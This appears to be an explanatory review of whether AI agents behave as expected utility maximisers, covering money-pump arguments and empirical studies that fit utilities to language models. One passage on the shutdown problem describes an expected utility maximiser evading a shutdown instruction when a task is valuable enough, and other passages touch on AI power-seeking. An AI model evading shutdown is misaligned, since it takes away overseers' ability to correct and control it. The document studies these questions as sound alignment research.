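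An engineer could avoid this by having the world program return expected utility instead of an outcome. But the engineer would have to supply the probabilities and utilities, and the agent would then be maximising expected utility, using proofs to do the arithmetic.

Some of those probabilities may be hard to supply, because an agent can be unsure of something that logic settles, such as what a long program will print. Levine describes logical induction, a method that prices unproved sentences like shares and revises the prices as proofs come in. The prices must prevent any reasonably fast trader from making unlimited profits at limited risk. These prices could give the courier something like a probability that another robot's program will block the short route, but they could not give it the value of arriving late.

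## Whether an agent without a utility function can be exploited

Agents that follow rules, goals or proofs can choose without utilities. According to a well-known argument, this difference in design stops mattering once an agent is capable enough, because an agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory can be exploited for a certain loss, and a capable agent won't let that happen.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this argument to AI in a 2008 talk, saying that neural nets, theorem provers and production systems (collections of if-then rules) all face the same pressures (*AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro 2009). Trading partners profit from an agent's irrational choices, and rival species exploit similar weaknesses in evolution, but both punish only the weaknesses they are currently exploiting. Omohundro expected a system that can rewrite itself to look for every possible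 weakness and remove those it could fix without using too many resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, gave a longer version of the argument in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He defines a dominated strategy as one that does strictly worse than another available strategy by the agent's own standards.

The argument has three premises, and anyone who wants to use it for predictions needs a fourth:

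1. An agent that violates any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms will accept some series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain.
2. Sufficiently capable agents will not accept such trades.
3. An agent that satisfies the axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility.
4. Knowing that an agent acts in this way tells us something useful about what it will do.

The third premise is the representation theorem. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales rejects the other three.

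### Paying to go in a circle

The courier that takes whichever route is more likely to do better has cyclic preferences when three traffic patterns are equally likely. It prefers North to Middle, Middle to South, and South to North. Suppose it has a permit for Middle and ten units of charge, and a dispatcher sells permit swaps for one unit of charge each.

| Offer | Permit after the swap | Charge left | Why the courier accepts |
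|---|---|---|---|
| North for Middle | North | 9 | North does better in two of the three patterns |
| South for North | South | 8 | South does better in two of the three patterns |
| Middle for South | Middle | 7 | Middle does better in two of the three patterns |

The courier ends with the permit it started with and has lost three units of charge. It could have kept all ten by refusing every offer. The exploitation works as long as one unit of charge matters less to the courier than the differences between arriving on time, arriving late and getting stranded.

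Planning ahead sometimes helps. If the dispatcher leaves after the first refusal, a courier that knows about all three offers can work backwards. It would accept the last offer, so buying South means ending up with Middle, which it likes less than North. It therefore buys North and refuses South.

But the dispatcher can also come back three times whatever the courier does, each time offering to sell it the route it prefers to its current one. On the last visit, the courier will buy. Knowing this, on the second visit it is choosing between moving one step around the cycle and moving two, and it prefers two. On the first visit, it is choosing between two steps and three, and it prefers three. A courier that plans perfectly buys all three swaps and ends with Middle and seven units.

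Committing to a plan prevents this loss. Before the first visit, the courier can compare making no swaps, one, two or three. Making three swaps is worse than making none in every traffic pattern, so it rules that plan out. It can't find a best plan among the remaining three because its preferences are still cyclic, but it can pick one and stick to it. If it plans to make one swap, it later has to refuse to swap North for South, even though it prefers South at that moment.

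The argument against cyclic preferences doesn't determine which option an agent should rank first. Yudkowsky notes that three pizza toppings can be strictly ranked in six ways, and that an agent with any of these rankings won't pay for a series of trades that returns it to the topping it started with.

### Trading between unranked options

Incomplete preferences are harder to exploit. Goals leave many outcomes unranked, so suppose the courier wants to serve a clinic, to serve a school and to keep its battery full, but has time for only one delivery. It has these possible outcomes:

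- A+: it serves the clinic and has a full battery.
- A: it serves the clinic and is one unit short of a full battery.
- B: it serves the school and has a full battery.

A+ is better than A, but B is not ranked against either. The courier starts with A+. The dispatcher offers B in exchange for A+, then A in exchange for B. If the courier accepts both offers, it ends with A when it could have kept A+.

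The philosopher Elliott Thornley discusses this kind of money pump in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) and credits it to Ruth Chang, another philosopher. He points out that the agent's preferences don't force it to make either trade. A courier that tosses a coin at each offer loses the unit of charge only a quarter of the time, whereas the courier with cyclic preferences preferred every swap.

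A courier can prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. Thornley tests for indifference by improving one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose the first if it gets an extra dollar. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Similarly, the unit of charge doesn't settle the courier's choice between the clinic and the school.

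Under Thornley's proposed rule, such an agent doesn't choose an option if it strictly prefers one it turned down earlier. A courier that has given up A+ for B then refuses to trade B for A. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer A to B. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that Sami Petersen developed this reply into a formal choice rule in 2023.

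The rule requires the courier to remember every option it has turned down. To guarantee that the rule never conflicts with the agent's preferences, Thornley also assumes that strict preferences are transitive, that the agent knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. His proof considers a case where the rule excludes Y because the agent turned down a better option, X, and leaves only Z, which is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Everything the agent could get by continuing was therefore worse than X, so an agent that foresaw this would have taken X.

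Without foresight, the courier can get stuck. After it switches to the school delivery, the school may close, and the courier can then only serve the clinic with less charge or deliver nothing. Both options are worse than A+, and the rule excludes them. Thornley would blame the resulting loss on the courier's lack of knowledge, not on its preferences.

| Method | What the courier must remember | What it must foresee | Against the dispatcher who keeps returning | Against trades between unranked options |
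|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning ahead | Nothing | All later offers and its own responses | It buys all three swaps | It may still lose, because it can't predict how it will choose between unranked options |
| Thornley's rule | Every option it turned down | Later offers and its own responses, to avoid conflicts with its preferences | If it buys North first, the rule excludes both options by the third visit | It avoids the loss |
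| Committing to a plan | The plan | The offers, so that it can rule out dominated plans | It avoids the loss but must refuse a swap it wants | It avoids the loss |

### Does avoiding losses produce a utility function?

A courier can follow Thornley's rule without becoming an as-if maximiser. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) describes an expected utility maximiser as choosing from the options still available, regardless of its past choices. But under Thornley's rule, a courier's choice between B and A depends on its past choices. It must keep B if it gave up A+ to get it, and may choose either if it never had A+.

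The courier's choices on different days also may not fit any single utility function over these outcomes. Suppose it chooses A over B on Monday and B over A+ on Tuesday. A utility function that fit both choices would have to assign A at least as much utility as B, and B at least as much as A+. A would then have at least as much utility as A+, but the courier always prefers A+ to A.

A defender of the argument can reply by considering the two days together. The courier served the clinic on Monday and the school on Tuesday, and used an extra unit of charge. If it had swapped the two deliveries, it would have made both with a full battery on both days. If the order of the deliveries doesn't matter to it, it has followed a dominated strategy. Yudkowsky makes the same argument about people who trade fruit. If no set of relative values explains someone's trades, they could have rearranged the trades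 to end up with more of some fruit and no less of any other.

Thornley's rule prevents this loss only if the options the courier remembers are plans for both days. In that case, the courier remembers on Tuesday that it could have chosen "school, then clinic with a full battery" on Monday, so the rule prevents it from completing the worse plan. The more choices the courier treats as a single sequence, the more consistent its trade-offs have to be.

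In one common model, an agent that avoids dominated plans acts as if it were maximising a single utility function within any one sequence of choices. In this model, the agent's incomplete preferences come from several utility functions, and it prefers one plan to another only if the first is at least as good by all of them and better by at least one. If there are finitely many plans and the agent can also toss coins to choose between them, every undominated plan maximises some weighted sum of the utility functions. But the agent's choices in another sequence may fit different weights, so no single weighted sum has to predict its choices in both.

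### Are there coherence theorems?

Thornley's broader complaint is that no theorem establishes the first premise, although writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems" as establishing it. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that some agents will accept bets that are guaranteed to lose money, but they constrain degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem connects undominated policies with expected utility, but assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues for all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but his arguments for three of them assume the fourth, completeness.

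One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title plainly wrong and wanted a stronger case against completeness. Yudkowsky's description of coherence theorems is looser than the one Thornley attacks. It covers a large family of results, each of which links avoiding one kind of self-defeating behaviour to one kind of consistency. That is a reasonable use of the word "theorem", but the description does not by itself show that an agent with incomplete preferences will lose anything.

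Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to predict behaviour, though he doesn't defend this view in detail. His own objection to the first premise is about continuity. Suppose the courier won't accept any risk of blocking a fire exit. It will give up one unit of charge to remove the risk, whether that risk is 10%, 0.1% or 0.001%. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation, because the courier gives up the same amount each time while the benefit shrinks towards nothing. But the courier gets a lower risk in return, so this isn't a sure loss.

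### Would a capable agent avoid every loss?

The second premise relies on pressure against inefficient behaviour from developers, competitors and the AI systems themselves. Bales doubts that this pressure would remove every weakness. Company boards that vote by majority can have cyclic preferences, yet many survive in competitive markets. A weakness harms an agent only if the agent faces the wrong series of choices, which usually requires someone who knows about the weakness and can exploit it. The dispatcher, for example, has to know the courier's preferences and control the permits. A dishonest dispatcher could also lie about the traffic, and satisfying the axioms would not protect the courier from that.

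Removing a weakness also takes effort that could make a system better at something else, such as understanding financial markets. An agent may even have reason to keep its cyclic preferences. Suppose the courier designs a successor that ranks North above Middle and Middle above South. The successor will pay to move from South to North, even though the original courier prefers South to North.

Computing consistent choices can also take too much computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Modibo Camara showing that agents can efficiently compute choices that satisfy the axioms for some simple classes of utility functions, but not for a large class of others. An agent with one of the harder functions can either approximate the best choice and violate the axioms, or satisfy the axioms and give up on doing even approximately well by its original utility function.

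Yudkowsky accepts that perfect consistency is usually impossible to compute, but argues that people may not be able to see the remaining inconsistencies in a much more capable machine, so it would look consistent to them. This argument is strongest for simple mistakes. It doesn't cover incomplete preferences if an agent can keep them without making a mistake.

Grace (2021) defends a weaker claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She treats consistency as a pressure that affects agents' behaviour in combination with their existing preferences and beliefs. Bales similarly thinks exploitation may push AI systems towards behaving like expected utility maximisers, especially in situations they often encounter or in which others are likely to exploit them.

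For beliefs, the logical induction method that Levine describes sets a similarly limited standard, because it still allows traders some profit at the agent's expense. Expected utility theory can remain a working assumption without the exploitation argument. Tarsney uses it to define rational pursuit of a goal when he analyses whether AI agents will seek power, though he says he is sceptical that exploitation would force agents to satisfy it.

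### What the argument shows about behaviour

Even if all of the premises were true, the argument would establish only how an agent behaves. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. If Robert spends $1,000,000 to save one life and turns down a $100,000 machine that would save three, he could save more lives by moving the money. If he can't save more lives by moving money, his choices fit some consistent price for a life, apart from complications with options too large for the remaining budget. Suppose he accepts every option below $500,000 a life and rejects every option above $600,000, and there are no options in between. Prices of $510,000 and $590,000 both fit his choices, and he may never have thought of either.

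In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro made the stronger claim that self-improving AI systems would represent their goals as utility functions. He argued that a system that changes its own program needs a clear record of its goals so that later versions keep pursuing them. The money pumps don't establish his claim, and a symbolic agent may already have a clear record in the form of explicit goals. It needs something more only when its goals conflict, as when Omohundro's example robot has to choose between chess and checkers. Even then, the robot could rank its goals by priority. *AI prediction case study 5* also objects that being exploitable doesn't by itself give an AI system a drive to become an expected utility maximiser.

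Another problem with the behavioural conclusion is that every policy fits some utility function. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, concludes in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that a system may act as if it maximised expected utility without seeking resources or resisting being switched off. For example, there is no obvious way to exploit a robot that constantly twitches, but it doesn't pursue a goal in the ordinary sense.

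A utility function chosen to fit the behaviour can also explain away a money pump. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. If it values a banana most at the first swap, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third, it gets what it wants every time. The courier that bought three permits could also have preferences like this. We can say that either agent lost something only if we assume that it doesn't care about the order of events for its own sake.

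Defenders can make that assumption explicit. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) considers a world without chance in which values depend only on the state at a final time. This restriction rules out some behaviour. Suppose the courier could finish at either the north or the south depot on each of two days, with everything else the same at the end. If it always strictly prefers one of these final states, it can't choose north on one day and south on the next. Defenders can also argue that training often rewards results, so it will tend to remove preferences for running in circles. This is a good reason to expect some systems to care about outcomes, but it comes from how people train them, not from the axioms.

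Shah allows for arguments of this kind and denies only that intelligence alone implies goals. He also expects a system that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to usually pursue goals, because a function has to be fairly simple for anyone to write it down. So it matters to his question whether a system contains a utility function or merely behaves in a way that a utility function can describe.

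### Leaving preferences incomplete on purpose

If agents can avoid exploitation without complete preferences, designers may have reasons to leave some options unranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that many AI systems should work like tools, doing a task in one context without trying to influence anything beyond it. Classical planners and theorem provers already work this way, because they stop when they find an answer or run out of time, and don't represent themselves in the world.

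An assistant that works in many contexts is harder to keep within bounds. Suppose the courier earns a reward of 5 for each lunch it delivers and 2 for each spare part, and maximises the total. It then has a reason to persuade its owner to order more lunches. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the courier should compare two histories only if the owner gives the same instructions at the same times in both. It would still try to deliver each parcel well, but it would have no preference between a day of lunches and a day of spare parts, and so no steady reason to influence the orders. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into large systems. The two-day example also suggests that a courier that makes its trade-offs consistent over its whole working life might begin to act as if it preferred some orders to others.

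In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) make two related proposals. The first is that robots that learn what a person wants from the person's choices should allow for incomplete preferences, meaning that the person may be unable to compare some options. Developers often ask people to pick the better of two answers without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone forced to pick may choose differently the next time, and so appear irrational. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot that learns from a fully rational person will always leave decisions to that person, but this guarantee can fail when the person appears irrational.

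Benavoli and colleagues' second proposal addresses the shutdown problem of how to build a useful agent that shuts down when told to and doesn't try to cause or prevent the instruction. If evading a shutdown loses 100 units of utility and finishing a task gains 101, an expected utility maximiser will evade the shutdown. If the penalty is raised, it will still evade the shutdown when the task is valuable enough. Benavoli and colleagues instead give the shutdown instruction lexical priority, so that no amount of success at the task can compensate for disobeying it. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because one consideration is infinitely more important than another, and they violate the continuity axiom.

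This priority solves the problem when the robot knows whether an action evades the shutdown, but it can make the robot useless when the robot is uncertain. If leaving the depot raises the chance of missing a shutdown instruction from one in a million to two in a million, a courier robot with this priority will stay in the depot, however valuable the delivery.

A designer might tell the courier to ignore differences in risk smaller than one percentage point, but this would make it exploitable. Suppose a dispatcher offers it five jobs in a row, each of which earns one unit of charge and adds half a percentage point of risk. The courier accepts all five, adding 2.5 percentage points of risk in total. The dispatcher then offers to remove that added risk in exchange for six units of charge, and the courier agrees. It ends up with its original level of risk and one unit less charge than it started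 with. The designer could avoid this loss by having the courier treat any total risk below 1% as zero, but would then have to accept a risk of up to 1%.

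## Testing language models for utility functions

Researchers can test whether a language model's choices fit a utility function, even though nobody wrote one into the model. A good fit may mean only that the function summarises the choices used to fit it. The fit would mean more if the function also predicted new choices, and more still if the network computed utilities and used them to choose.

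### Five hundred outcomes in pairs

The best-known test, in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The researchers showed a model two outcomes, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They swapped the order of the options and usually repeated each prompt ten times. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some, favouring pairs that seemed close in value or contained outcomes they had rarely compared.

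To turn the answers into utilities, they used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If the means are 1.5 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore come from how consistently a model chooses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured the gaps with gambles instead, and the two methods need not agree.

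Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-source models, from families such as Llama and Qwen, and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared models mainly by their scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects.

| Property | How they measured it | Result for larger or more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How confidently a model picks one outcome across repetitions and both orders | More confident |
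| Transitivity | How often three random outcomes form a cycle | Below 1% for the largest models |
| Fit | How well the fitted utilities predict comparisons left out of the fitting | More accurate |
| Expected utility | The gap between a lottery's fitted utility and the average utility of its prizes | Smaller gap |
| Valuing means to an end | How well utilities in 20 two-step scenarios match the value of where each step is likely to lead | Closer match |
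| Maximisation | How often a model's answer to an open question is the option with its highest fitted utility | Above 60% for the largest models |

Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, so 1% is low. But random triples are a fairly easy test when the outcomes range from a free kayak to an asteroid disaster, because cycles are more likely among outcomes of similar value.

The lottery result is more informative, because the fitting doesn't force a lottery's utility to equal the average utility of its prizes. Some lotteries had stated odds, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. For others, the model had to judge the odds itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be the average for the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. For these lotteries too, the gap between the lottery's utility and the average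 tended to be smaller in models with higher MMLU scores (a correlation of −0.68).

These trends fit the idea that capable agents come under pressure to be coherent, but nobody was exploiting the models. Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar utilities, and they suspect overlapping training data is the reason. A model that learns from text which outcomes people consider better could acquire a consistent ranking without being penalized for inconsistency.

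### Choices without a neutral option

The completeness measure has a problem because the prompt doesn't let a model say that it has no preference or can't compare the options. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as GPT-4o's way of expressing indifference and count it as a 50–50 choice. Averaging over both orders made the utilities fit better for a wide range of models, which supports this interpretation.

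However, an incomplete preference would produce the same pattern. Thornley's test could distinguish the two by improving one option slightly, here by raising the $3,000 to $3,001, but the jumps to $1,000 and $10,000 are too large for that.

The lack of a neutral option matters most for the paper's most alarming result, an estimate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form *a* × ln(*N*) + *b* to GPT-4o's utilities for saving *N* people from each country, then calculated which numbers of lives had equal utility.

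Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o about the same 11 countries using two answer scales. On a four-point scale that forced it to favour one country, GPT-4o again ranked some countries' lives above others. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose the middle for every pair. (They averaged the ratings and did not recalculate the exchange rates.)

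Both sets of answers fit a utility function, but only one of the functions values lives in every country equally. The experiment therefore casts doubt on which utilities GPT-4o has, not on whether its answers are coherent. The neutral answers aren't necessarily more genuine, since training may have taught GPT-4o to say that all lives are equal. A test meant to predict how it would allocate medical aid should resemble the real decision, including whether GPT-4o can divide the aid equally. In a study of 24 language models, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that forced choices mix real preferences with artifacts of the test.

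The evidence on wording is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. Khan and colleagues gave opinion surveys to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. Reversing the answer scale, or asking for a number instead of the full answer, often changed the results by more than the standard deviation between countries in human surveys. These findings are compatible because Mazeika and colleagues kept the forced choice between two outcomes, while Khan and colleagues changed how the models had to answer.

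### Different questions about the same values

If a model has stable cardinal utilities, different ways of asking about them should give matching numbers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this for models that estimate a person's preferences from a written description, as a shopping assistant might. The researchers asked the models for the most the person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room and, separately, how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as good as another.

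Suppose a model answers that the person would pay up to $300 for one hotel room and $240 for another, and both cost $200. When asked how much the first room's price would have to rise to make the two offers equally good, the model should answer $60. If it answers $20, no pair of dollar values for the rooms fits all three answers.

Ford and colleagues asked six models 300 questions, 15 times each. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen 3.6 27B and GPT-OSS 120B. They divided the questions into nine groups and looked for the dollar values that best fitted each group. The remaining errors were too large to be due to chance in all nine groups for five of the models, and in four groups for Qwen. The typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels.

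In 2% to 12.5% of the comparisons, depending on the model, its answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers. A shopping assistant's recommendation could therefore depend on which kind of question its programmer chose. The test assumes that an offer's value is the item's value minus its price. It also has no human comparison group, so it doesn't show that the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for.

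Context can also change a model's choices. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure rather than practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect. These shifts are consistent with expected utility theory if a treat counts as a different outcome from an ordinary purchase, but a utility function over products alone can't represent them.

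### Measuring goal-directedness

A utility function that predicts behaviour well is only informative if it does better than a prediction that assumes no utility function. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base a measure on this comparison, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a single choice between *n* actions, a given utility function predicts action *a* in situation *s* with probability

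p(*a* | *s*) = exp(β × EU(*a*, *s*)) / Σ exp(β × EU(*b*, *s*)),

where the sum runs over all available actions *b*. The number β describes how reliably the agent picks better actions. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. The score is

MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [ln p(*a* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*)],

where the average is over the situations the agent meets and the actions it takes.

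In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting β makes the predicted probability 0.8 as well. The average log probability of the mouse's choice is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. A random guess gets ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. The same calculation for other mice shows how much the score depends on what the utility function may cover.

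| Behaviour | Score if utility depends on getting the cheese | Score if utility depends on the direction moved |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Random | 0 | 0 |

The mouse that always goes left is like the courier that always takes the long route, because any fixed behaviour fits some utility function. If utility may depend on both the mouse's direction and the cheese's position, every mouse with a fixed response to each position therefore scores 0.69. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues recommend leaving the agent's own actions out of the utility function, and they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

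They also prove that a system scores zero for anything it can't affect. A model's answers to the survey of 500 outcomes are therefore no evidence of goal-directedness towards lower poverty, because choosing "A" doesn't change the poverty rate. To measure goal-directedness, researchers would need a task in which the model's actions affect the outcome. The measure is also limited because it requires running different policies in the environment, and a low score may only mean that the researchers overlooked what the system is pursuing.

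Xu and Rivera tried to extend their ratio to a language model, Llama-2-7B. They trained some versions on every token (a word or piece of a word) of solutions to maths problems, and others on only one or ten random tokens per solution. These were meant to be analogous to dense and sparse rewards. A classifier could tell the versions apart by their internal activity, even when the versions had trained on a different set of maths problems. This shows that the training method changes a model's internal activity in a detectable way, but not that any version pursued a goal.

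### From stated preferences to actions

The open-ended questions in *Utility Engineering* go slightly beyond stated preferences towards actions. One question was which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, but they were still only describing a choice.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The utilities predicted 94.4% of choices left out of the fitting. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, reports that the models again valued lives unequally, for example rating people from sub-Saharan African countries above people from Western European ones.

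Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. Each prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. A panel of language models compared pairs of entries without information about which outcome each prompt had promised.

| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
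| Added instruction to make an effort against none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or similar) against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

Promising a high-utility outcome made no detectable difference to quality. A simple instruction improved the models' work, so they hadn't already been doing their best. The result therefore can't be explained by supposing that they were utility maximisers indifferent to effort, which would do their best for any outcome they liked at all. Promising a harmful outcome, however, can affect quality. Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this may be a learned response to harmful requests and not a general tendency to weigh outcomes.

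Models' preferences do predict some of their other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found, in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, that models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their patterns of refusal, while effects on task performance were mixed or absent. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict their choices in the final round of games, when the models had no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would take for themselves.

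Fitting utilities to decisions works better than fitting them to stated preferences, but has limits. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models medical cases and asked separately for the probability of an illness and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then used the same kind of formula as MEG to estimate which disutilities for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral best explained the decisions. If these are 1, 4 and 0.5, for example, an expected utility maximiser diagnoses the illness when its probability is above 0.5, rules it out below 0.125 and defers in between.

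This table gives the share of decisions that match those of an expected utility maximiser using the model's stated probabilities and each set of costs. For the last column, the researchers included the model's own probability in the prompt and estimated the costs again.

| Model | Costs the model reports | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
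| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models described their own trade-offs badly. Some of the agreement with the fitted costs is easy to achieve, because in some settings the models almost always deferred, and any sufficiently low cost of deferral fits that behavior.

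Yamin and colleagues also used the fitted costs to predict the effect of changing the prompt. When they told a model which costs to use, the predicted and actual improvements correlated at 0.56. When they instead gave it the correct probability of illness, the correlation was −0.26. An expected utility maximiser would have used the new probability with the same costs, but these models also began to act as if deferring were more costly. Re-estimating the costs after the change raised the correlation to 0.75, but this used the same decisions that the costs were supposed to predict.

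### Looking for values inside the network

Behaviour alone can't show whether a network computes values. Mazeika and colleagues therefore trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to estimate an outcome's utility from the internal activity that its description produced in the network. In larger models, these estimates predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices.

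A probe shows that information is present in a model, not that the model uses it to choose. For instance, a probe might detect how good most people would consider an outcome, and this would correlate with the model's answers even if something else produced those answers. A better test is to change the model's internal activity and see whether its choices change. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports a direction in the internal activity of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B that tracks which of two tasks a model will choose. According to a summary from MATS, a research training programme, a probe trained on the ordinary assistant also predicts and steers the choices of other personas, including an evil one with roughly opposite preferences.

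This is evidence of a mechanism for ranking options, but not of a single set of values. Mazeika and colleagues had likewise prompted Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians. The utilities fitted to its answers as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The same weights can therefore produce very different utility functions, so a fitted utility function describes a model under a particular prompt. Computing expected utilities would also require the network to combine values with probabilities, which neither set of probes was trained to detect.
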